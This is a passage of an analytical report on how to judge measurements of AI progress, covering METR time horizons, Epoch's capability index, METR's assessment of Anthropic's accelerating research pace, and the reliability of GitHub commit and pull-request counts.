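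The problem had appeared before at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down. The post also warns that one recent part of the range had only 14 tasks, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training for a few of them.

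Long tasks are also difficult to time. In the comments on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and that the rest had estimates. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

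By February 2026, METR's Joel Becker was "increasingly nervous" about the published measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Other methods gave very different estimates for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's index implied about 40 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on that index into 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6 and got 87 hours. A chart could show a slowdown, a steady trend or a sharp acceleration depending on which estimate it used.

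The new tasks in METR's November update give models some room to score higher again. Some of the tasks require judgement, where models are still weak. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. If every model scores zero on such a test, early progress is invisible, and the first successes will look like a sudden take-off.

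### Which way test faults bend a trend

Like METR's modelling choices, faults in a test bend a trend only when they affect some models more than others.

| Fault | Usual effect on the newest scores | Usual effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Too low | Bends it down |
| Wrong answer keys | Too low near the maximum | Bends it down |
| Test leakage | Too high | Bends it up |
| Replacing an old test with a harder one | Higher than on the old test | Bends it up where the two join |

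A saturated benchmark hides real gains because the best models have no room left to score higher. The effect on METR's time horizons is less predictable, because the fitted curve extends beyond the longest tasks tested and can give estimates that are too high or too low.

Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score a model can normally get. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of the answers are wrong in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If models always lose those marks, their scores can't exceed 93.5%, and a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 99% would appear as a rise from 84% to 93%. Converting the scores to logits would still show only about a third of the real gain in logits. A score well above 93.5% suggests that the model may have learned the errors in the key.

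Leakage means that test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It tends to favour newer models, because the test has been public for longer when developers train them. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence of leakage on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs. Models could name the faulty file from the bug description alone far more often in the benchmark's own projects than in others. Margondai and colleagues also cite estimates that leaked solutions and weak checks had inflated success rates severalfold.

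Changing a test suite can change a trend even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, its estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time for models since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. The new figure may well be more accurate, because the old suite had few long tasks. But a chart that joined old scores for old models to new scores for new models would show an acceleration caused by the switch. An analyst can avoid this by running some of the same models on both versions and comparing slopes within each.

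Even with a fixed set of tasks, difficulty for AI can rise unevenly with the time the tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes. This unevenness in the scale may explain part of the speed-up in 2024, but the rapid growth since then needs another explanation.

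Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated those times in different ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. It could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the times for long tasks would be too short, and its chart would understate how fast recent horizons have grown.

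## Judging AI capability scores

Capability scores clearly began rising faster in 2024. They may have accelerated again after late 2025, but this is less certain, and most of the evidence comes from one company that has kept much of it private.

### Time horizons by period

The doubling time of METR's time horizon depends on which models go into the fit. *METR Time Horizons* gives about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone.

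| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 and 2025 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| 2025 only | About 3 months | 16-fold |

The rows seem to show continuing acceleration from top to bottom, but the last row is weaker evidence because its 2025 models also belong to the row above, and a slope fitted to one year of models is much less certain than one fitted to two. The ECI provides a rough check. At five points per doubling, its slope of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 gives a doubling time of 7.2 months, and its later slope of 15.5 points a year gives 3.9 months. These figures match the first two rows but don't separately indicate a second speed-up. Some agreement is expected, because the five-point rule comes from comparing the two measures.

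A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suspected that noise had raised the newest 50% estimates, because recent growth at 80% success was slower. Another commenter replied that some METR staff thought the same about Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models.

Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Beyond about 30 minutes it does rise almost evenly, so doublings among today's leading models should be comparable. The size of the errors is a bigger problem. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a little over four months later. That implies a doubling every 2.6 months. But even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, METR's interval for Mythos Preview would correspond to doubling times from 1.3 to 5.5 months,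 a range that includes both a dramatic acceleration and a slowdown.

METR's update of 20 November covers only public models. Kinniment and colleagues state in its title that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

### Two ECI records above the trend

The ECI gives tighter estimates of recent models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, was then at about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points above the line, at the upper edge of the range. GPT-6 Astra was also above the line, which was still below 169 when OpenAI released that model.

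Neither score proves that the trend has changed. If the trend is steady, about one new record in 20 should land above a 90% range, and someone who checks four records in a row has nearly one chance in five of seeing at least one do so. Two scores in a row will also land above the middle of the forecast one time in four by chance.

A single model also has little effect on the fitted slope. If the 13 reasoning records used to fit Epoch AI's line were evenly spaced over two years, adding Fable 5.2 would raise the slope from 14 to about 15 points a year. Its six-point lead over the line is still substantial, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Records a year later should still be about six points above the old line if Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump, but about 20 points above it if the slope has doubled.

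### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, using data that outsiders lack. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

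Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

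METR's conclusion that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025 covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it is the AECI.

| Analysis | AECI slope since October 2025, relative to the earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Random error in the scores is unlikely to explain why the recent slope is 1.9 times the earlier one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and used a recent slope of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. If each score has a 2-point error, a slope fitted to seven records over a year has a standard error of 2.3 points a year, about a sixth of the 14-point difference between the two slopes.

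The wide range of estimates across methods of analysis is more worrying, because the 95% interval accounts for error within only one method. At the low end of the range, 1.1, there is almost no acceleration.

### Which models belong in the comparison

METR's chart includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of roughly 1.7 with an earlier Claude Haiku model, and that adding the latest of the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. He thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that scores jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then rose at the old rate. He writes that one could argue for this with public models alone.

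Some of the unreleased models may not add separate evidence. Two have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of them, which is three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, so dprkay suspects that each pair shares an underlying model. Including unreleased models can also make a trend look faster when progress hasn't sped up. If the older part of the series contains only released models and the newer part also contains models that were still in testing, the delay between building a model and plotting it shrinks. Cutting that delay by two months would raise the newest scores by about 2.5 points at the old rate of progress.

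A jump at Mythos Preview would also raise the measured slope. The model came out in April 2026, about halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. If scores rise steadily but jump in the middle of a year, a separate line fitted to that year is steeper by 1.5 times the size of the jump, or by about 1.1 times if the line has to meet the old trend at the start of the year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, so a steady rise of 15 points a year would be measured as 22 to 24 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.6. The jump could therefore account for much of the measured ratio of 1.9, but probably not all of it. The refits by dprkay support this, since a jump fits METR's chart well if the slope also increases, to 1.63 times its old value. That figure is 1.69 if the change of slope is delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview.

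METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its old slope is a poor baseline and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading. The public data do not show which explanation is right. For a claim about AI progress in general, 1.4 is more relevant because 1.9 covers only Anthropic.

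METR also lists possible errors in either direction. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look fast by comparison. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which would hide some recent progress.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the most informative evidence is mostly redacted. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

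Readers can therefore examine the AECI argument, but they have to take the rest on trust. METR acknowledges this, and also that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements but settled on a doubling.

One comparison between public and private evidence has been published. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and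 judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Several causes could make one company's scores rise faster, and each predicts something different about the future.

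| Cause | Expected trend | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Jumps at unusually large models, then a return to the old pace | Larger models that cost more to run |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A fast period that fades as this training uses up the budget | Large gains in code and mathematics, smaller gains elsewhere |
| One company catching up | Fast progress until it reaches the frontier, then the industry's pace | Little change in the industry-wide record |
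| AI speeding up AI research | A slope that keeps rising as models improve | More research per person, first at companies with the best internal models |

**Compute.** *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 ECI points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. To add another 14 points a year, it would have to grow about 40-fold a year. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

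A one-off increase in compute is easier to believe. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggests a model about five times as large. If its training compute also rose fivefold, that alone would add about 10 points. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted that in that case progress would slow again as compute returned to trend. METR's finding about compute growth does not rule out such a jump, as dprkay points out, but a jump does not explain why scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

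**Reinforcement learning.** The tasks in METR's assessment suit reinforcement learning because software or a language model can grade them. But companies had been scaling up this training since 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes much of its benefit. For reinforcement learning to double the pace again, its contribution would have to grow much faster than before, and dprkay suspects that it already uses too much of the compute budget for its share to double. Scoring the same models on messier tasks would test this explanation. If their slope on those tasks has not changed, better training on checkable tasks becomes a more likely cause.

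Anthropic's models had trailed on the ECI before Mythos Preview, and Todd thought that Anthropic might have just caught up. Catching up can add only as many points as a company was behind. The difference between ratios of 1.9 and 1.4 is about 7 points over the year, so catching up would explain it if Anthropic had started about half a year behind. It can't explain the remaining 1.4, which is the ratio for the industry as a whole, because the industry had no leader to catch up with. Anthropic has now set the ECI record, so if catching up was the main cause, Anthropic's slope should soon fall to the industry's.

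One model line can also catch up with another from the same company. With Mythos models left out, dprkay finds that the Opus line has recently risen by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. One likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Opus cannot keep rising faster than Mythos for long without overtaking it, so fitting both lines together can make a temporary gain look like a faster trend.

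**AI doing AI research.** METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted. It also thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025, which fits the timing. The new slope starts in October 2025, before Anthropic had Mythos Preview, and a new model takes time to affect research because researchers have to learn to use it and the next model then has to finish training.

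Hiring is another possible factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest cause. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. METR adds that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

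In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives about the same number, but raising the industry-wide ratio of 1.4 to the same power gives only 1.3. The difference matters because the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. A speed-up of 1.3 is roughly what he expected, but 1.7 would be a shock. Lifland and colleagues' own model, even with its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November.

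### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The growth rates of the two factors add up. Let s be the growth rate of software efficiency, c the growth rate of training compute, and a the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress. If c stays the same, software has to supply the whole speed-up, so its growth rate must rise by a factor of

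a + (a − 1)·c/s.

This factor is 3 for a doubling if software and compute had been contributing equally, and 2.5 if compute had been contributing half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, with the speed of software progress proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast without more experimental compute would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

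Her last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work, and a given uplift would no longer sustain the new pace. She therefore puts the uplift needed today at about 10, and says it could be substantially more or less.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. Before the last step, and with equal contributions throughout, the calculation gives:

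| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up | Uplift to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The data are consistent with an uplift of 2.6, which would mean that AI is a very good tool, and with an uplift of 9, which would mean that it does most of the work. The assumption of equal importance matters just as much. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, the required uplift is about 4 when labour counts for two-thirds, 6 when it counts for half and 16 when it counts for a third.

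Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This standard is demanding because AI has to speed up reading, meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition in the spring and considered even a fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time.

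Anthropic staff now informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her result, but this is weak confirmation. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey for its February risk report gave little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find such estimates hard to calibrate. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

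Todd had done similar arithmetic in the other direction, starting from reports of productivity, whereas Cotra started from METR's later estimate of the pace. Anthropic researchers reported a twofold median productivity uplift from Opus 4.6 in February and a fourfold average from Mythos Preview in April, though Greenblatt thought the true figure for Mythos was about 1.6. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold uplift would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, too little to explain the jump at Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of progress. Cotra's formula gives speed-ups of 1.1 for a 1.6-fold uplift and 1.5 for a fourfold one, so she and Todd largely agree about the conversion.

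Some of Todd's other doubts have weakened since then. He warned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might be a fluke, but several later models have also scored well above the old trend. His doubt about self-reported uplift still applies.

### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The simplest such extrapolation starts from METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. If each further gain of that size takes half as long as the last, the next takes six months, the one after it three months, and so on, so infinitely many gains fit into one more year.

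If the last gain took one year and each new gain comes m times as fast as the one before, all the remaining gains together take 1/(m − 1) years. METR's main estimate of m is 1.9, which gives about 13 months. The ends of its 95% interval, 2.8 and 1.5, give seven months and two years. The industry-wide ratio of 1.4 gives two and a half years, and the lowest ratio, 1.1, gives ten years.

The extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will repeat, but METR has measured only one. A single change to a new steady rate would also produce the ratio of 1.9. Whether the speed-up repeats depends on how strongly better models improve the next ones.

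Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, which continues even if companies stop adding staff and compute. It requires the product of three responses to exceed one:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The analysis sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Each e-fold improvement in algorithms adds 6.5 ECI points. For the feedback loop to be strong enough, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which is still too low, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

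Cotra's own figure can be tested the same way. If the uplift rose from 1 to 10 over the past year while the AECI rose 29 points, and AECI points are comparable to ECI points, labour productivity grew by about 8% per point. If labour accounts for only half of research effort, as she assumes, total effort grew by about 4% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. If nearly all of the uplift came with the last 10 points, productivity grew by about 26% per point and total effort by about 12%, which makes the conclusion much less clear. The timing of the uplift therefore matters as much as its size, and the public has no reliable data on the timing.

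The threshold is uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues do not know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam drew on the same model and argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

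He wrote that before METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards the new evidence as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. If Anthropic really doubled its pace without faster compute growth, a shortage of compute for experiments can't have been a hard limit so far, though it could still become one. Some algorithms also prove useful only in larger training runs, so researchers would stop finding them if compute stopped growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted.

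Lifland and colleagues are more confident and now expect an AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. The date depends on how they extrapolate. Extending self-reported uplift exponentially gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives a median of February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the forecast later.

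Revenue from better models could strengthen the loop by paying for more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could be short-lived. AI may be good at improving one part of training and poor at improving another, so that the slower part eventually limits overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the software that runs calculations on chips is already 50% efficient, better code can at most double its speed.

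The loop could also speed up without much effect on AI's other skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. Coding and optimisation tasks are easy to check, so AI could improve at them ever faster while improving at other work at the old rate. An index made mostly of checkable tasks would then show a sharp upward bend. METR calls the link between its benchmark result and broader real-world capability uncertain.

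## Judging code volume

Developers are producing far more code than a year ago, and the growth rate rose during 2026. But the steepest charts combine counts that use different definitions, and even an accurate count of code is weak evidence of how much useful software people get.

### What GitHub counts

Most claims about code volume rely on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026) defines a commit as a saved version of changes to a project. A push uploads one or more commits to GitHub. A pull request is a proposal to change a project, and a reviewer who accepts it merges the changes into the project.

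GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the 12 months to 30 September 2026. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives the report's totals as 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests. Commits rose 2.7-fold from 12.9 billion a year earlier, a doubling time of 8.5 months, and more than tripled in two years. If the two-year increase was between 3-fold and 3.5-fold, commits grew by only 13% to 32% in the first of those years, so growth sped up a great deal in the second.

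GitHub's monthly figures look even more dramatic. In April, GitHub (2026) reported a record 1.4 billion commits in a month. By August the figure was 2.9 billion (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). GitHub's engineers then reported 7.38 billion for September.

| Period | Monthly commits | Growth per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to August | 1.4 to 2.9 billion | 20% | 3.8 months |
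| August to September | 2.9 to 7.38 billion | 154% | About 3 weeks |

These three points bend sharply upward on a log axis, but they show an acceleration only if they all measure the same thing.

### Three totals for one year

Counts of "commits" for 2025 differ widely, so their apparent growth depends on which count is used. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported 986 million commits in the year to August 2025. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, worked with GitHub on its own count and found close to 5 billion for 2025. The comparison figure in the 2026 report is 12.9 billion.

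| Total used for 2025 | Apparent growth to 34.3 billion |
|---|---|
| 986 million | 35-fold |
| Close to 5 billion | 7-fold |
| 12.9 billion | 2.7-fold |

The smallest total seems to be a count of pushes. The 2025 report gives an average of 82.19 million "code pushes" a month, which comes to 986 million a year. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text for the same number.

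The 2025 report also covered only public projects unless noted otherwise, and it excluded bots that GitHub could identify. The 2026 totals generally include private projects too, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

These differences can explain most of the gap. Public projects received 18.5% of all contributions in 2025. If they also received 18.5% of pushes, the 986 million public pushes imply about 5.3 billion pushes in total. At the 1.9 commits per push that GitHub counted in 2026, those pushes would have contained about 10 billion commits. Bots and the one-month difference between the two reporting years could account for much of the rest of the 12.9 billion.

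EconoTimes reports that GitHub recalculated its 2024 and 2025 push totals with matching definitions and a 12-month window to make the years comparable. The figure of 12.9 billion commits probably comes from this recalculation, since it matches neither of the other totals. Year-on-year growth should therefore be calculated from that figure.

The mismatch had already produced a misleading headline. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying that there were 1 billion commits in 2025 and that developers were now making 275 million a week. That pace comes to about 14 billion a year, and a month later Daring Fireball (2026) ran the headline *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year*. Compared with the recalculated total of 12.9 billion, the increase is about 11%. That may be too low, because the weekly figure may have left out activity that the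 recalculated total includes.

Daigle's own statement gave a reason to doubt the 14-fold rise in commits. He reported that use of GitHub Actions, the service that automatically tests and builds code after a change, had grown from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion. If commits had risen 14-fold, developers would have had to spend far less testing and building time on each one.

### Monthly figures that do not add up

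The monthly figures for 2026 can't all share a definition with the yearly total. Suppose every month from October to April had 1.4 billion commits, the record in GitHub's April post, and May, June and July each had 2.9 billion. With September's 7.38 billion, those 11 months come to 25.9 billion. For the year to reach 34.3 billion, August would need 8.4 billion commits, which is more than September's total and nearly three times the figure GitHub gave in August.

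September 2025 provides another check. EconoTimes reports that commits in September 2026 were more than five times the number a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold increase. September 2025 must have had between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits, about as many as the month that GitHub described as a record in a post in April 2026. Yet GitHub said in the same post that work with AI agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

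The April and August figures most likely come from a narrower count. September's figure fits the yearly total better, since it leaves an average of 2.4 billion for the other 11 months. But the engineers reported it separately from the annual report, so that match is uncertain too. A chart should not show the increase from 2.9 to 7.38 billion as one month's growth.

### When growth sped up

A safer test compares only matching periods. The yearly total of commits rose 2.7-fold, while the September count rose five- to sixfold. If commits had grown at one steady rate for two years, both would have risen by the same factor, so growth must have been faster near the end.

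The yearly total supports the same conclusion. Steady growth from September 2025 to September 2026 would have produced 44 to 47 billion commits over the 12 months, but GitHub counted 34.3 billion, so most of the rise must have come late. For example, commits could have grown 6% to 8% a month until May and about 35% a month from June. The doubling time would then have fallen to 2.3 months, from roughly 9 to 12. EconoTimes reports that GitHub also saw activity pick up around June, as models improved and agent tools spread.

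If the September count and the yearly totals share a definition, the data rule out a single steady exponential. A growth rate that started near zero and climbed steadily all year would fit almost as well as a break to a faster rate. Deciding between these would take a full monthly series under one definition.

Pull requests accelerated too. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March and more than 40% in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

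| Comparison | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, yearly total | 2.7-fold | 8.5 months |
| Commits, September to September | 5- to 6-fold | 4.6 to 5.2 months |
| Merged pull requests, year on year | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Agent-started pull requests, March to September | 6-fold | 2.3 months |
| All pull requests, March to September (implied) | Up to 2.6-fold | At least 4.4 months |

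The sixfold rise in agent-started pull requests combines a 2.4-fold rise in the agents' share with growth of about 2.5-fold in all pull requests. This pattern can't continue for long, because the share is already 40% and can rise only another 2.5-fold before it reaches 100%. After that, agent-started requests can grow no faster than all pull requests, so their curve will become less steep on a log axis even if AI keeps improving. GitHub also calls its figure for the share a minimum, because it counts only agents it can detect. Better detection could therefore raise the curve without any change in how people work.

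The load on GitHub has grown, whatever the exact rate. In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time. Tom's Hardware reports that the company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year.

### Automation and smaller commits

A commit has no fixed size. An agent that commits after every step may make 50 commits while writing a program that a developer would write in an afternoon and commit once. In 2025, GitHub described smaller and more frequent commits as "more of the norm", so some of the growth in commits probably comes from dividing work into smaller pieces.

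AI agents can make commits (saved changes to code) very often. Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* reports that agents made 695 commits an hour for two weeks, or about 234,000 in total, while rewriting the software project Bun in another programming language. GitHub's *Still Committing Like Crazy* lists 1.63 million commits by all of the site's users in one week of 2011, or about 9,700 an hour. The hourly rate for this one rewrite in 2026 was about 7% of the rate for the whole site in 2011.

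Rickard, who is building a competing service, wants to store a snapshot of every step an agent takes. If that became common, the number of commits could multiply again even if developers released the same software.

The number of commits per push can also change. It fell from 3.5 in 2011 to 1.9 in 2026, so the growth factor for commits was only about 55% of that for pushes. Commit counts also depend on whether they cover every branch or only the finished project. Many teams use squash merging, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes as combining several small commits into one meaningful commit, so a count of the finished project includes only the combined commit.

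Pull requests are somewhat harder to inflate, since someone has to accept them, but their size varies too. GitHub now recommends teaching coding agents to split a large pull request into an ordered stack of smaller ones, which makes review easier but also raises the count. GitHub also warns that Dependabot, which updates the outside code a project relies on, can open too many pull requests under its default settings.

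Filtering out automation used to be a reasonable remedy. guenhter's *GitHub Language Trends* removes accounts with "bot" in their name, known automation tools and any account with more than 1,000 events in a month. It also drops all pushes to any project that receives more than 100 in a month. These rules suit an index of programming languages, but in a chart of growth they would remove many developers just when they began to rely on agents, which could hide a real increase. Leaving automation in could create a false increase, so a careful analyst would plot the series both with and without it.

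Comparing projects with and without agents doesn't solve the problem either. Projects created in 2026 that had an instruction file for an AI agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. But people who plan a large project may be more likely to write such a file, and GitHub itself presents the gap as a correlation.

### From merged code to software people use

A better measure of value would track whether developers merge the code, release it as an app or a package (reusable code that other programmers can install), and find people who use it. Growth can shrink at each step. Chen and Stratton found that only part of the gain in coding productivity inside companies reached software output.

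In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge tested this idea in his essay *Where's the Shovelware?* Shovelware is low-effort software that people release in bulk. Judge reasoned that if AI made programmers several times as productive, the amount of new software, much of it bad, should have risen sharply. He charted new mobile apps, computer games, website names and public GitHub projects, and found no such rise. He concluded that the claimed productivity gains were not real.

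The argument is a good check on claims of a general tenfold speed-up, because releases are harder to inflate than commits. It is weaker evidence against smaller gains. Private projects received 81.5% of GitHub contributions in 2025, and most company software never appears in an app store. A team that works 30% faster may also improve its existing product instead of launching another. Releases also lag behind the code, so a chart that ends in mid-2025 could not show the effect of agents that became popular the following winter.

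At least one of these signs has since changed. GitHub users created 121 million projects in the year to August 2025, or about 10 million a month. By April 2026, the monthly peak was 20 million. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the increase, but people are clearly starting more projects. Daring Fireball had argued that the revolutionary part of AI coding is that people use it to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, so the amount of code humans write by hand may have changed little.

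The number of new projects is still only a sign of supply. An abandoned experiment and a widely used program each count as one project, or as one entry in an app store or package registry. Suppose monthly releases triple from 1,000 to 3,000, while the number that reach 10,000 users rises from 50 to 60. Total releases have grown by 200%, but widely used releases have grown by only 20%. Updating Judge's test would require counting new apps and packages under a fixed definition, then counting how many still have users some months later.

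More code also means more work for reviewers. About 87% of agent-started pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of others, so each often takes more checking. Hiller (2026), in *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead*, reports that low-quality AI pull requests were taking up project maintainers' time. GitHub has since introduced limits on pull requests to help projects control the volume.

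Reviewers may already have been giving each change less attention before the surge. In 2025, pull requests rose 20% and issues (bug reports and feature requests) rose 11%. The number of comments on them hardly changed, so each one received about 15% fewer comments on average. That could mean hastier review, simpler changes or more discussion elsewhere.

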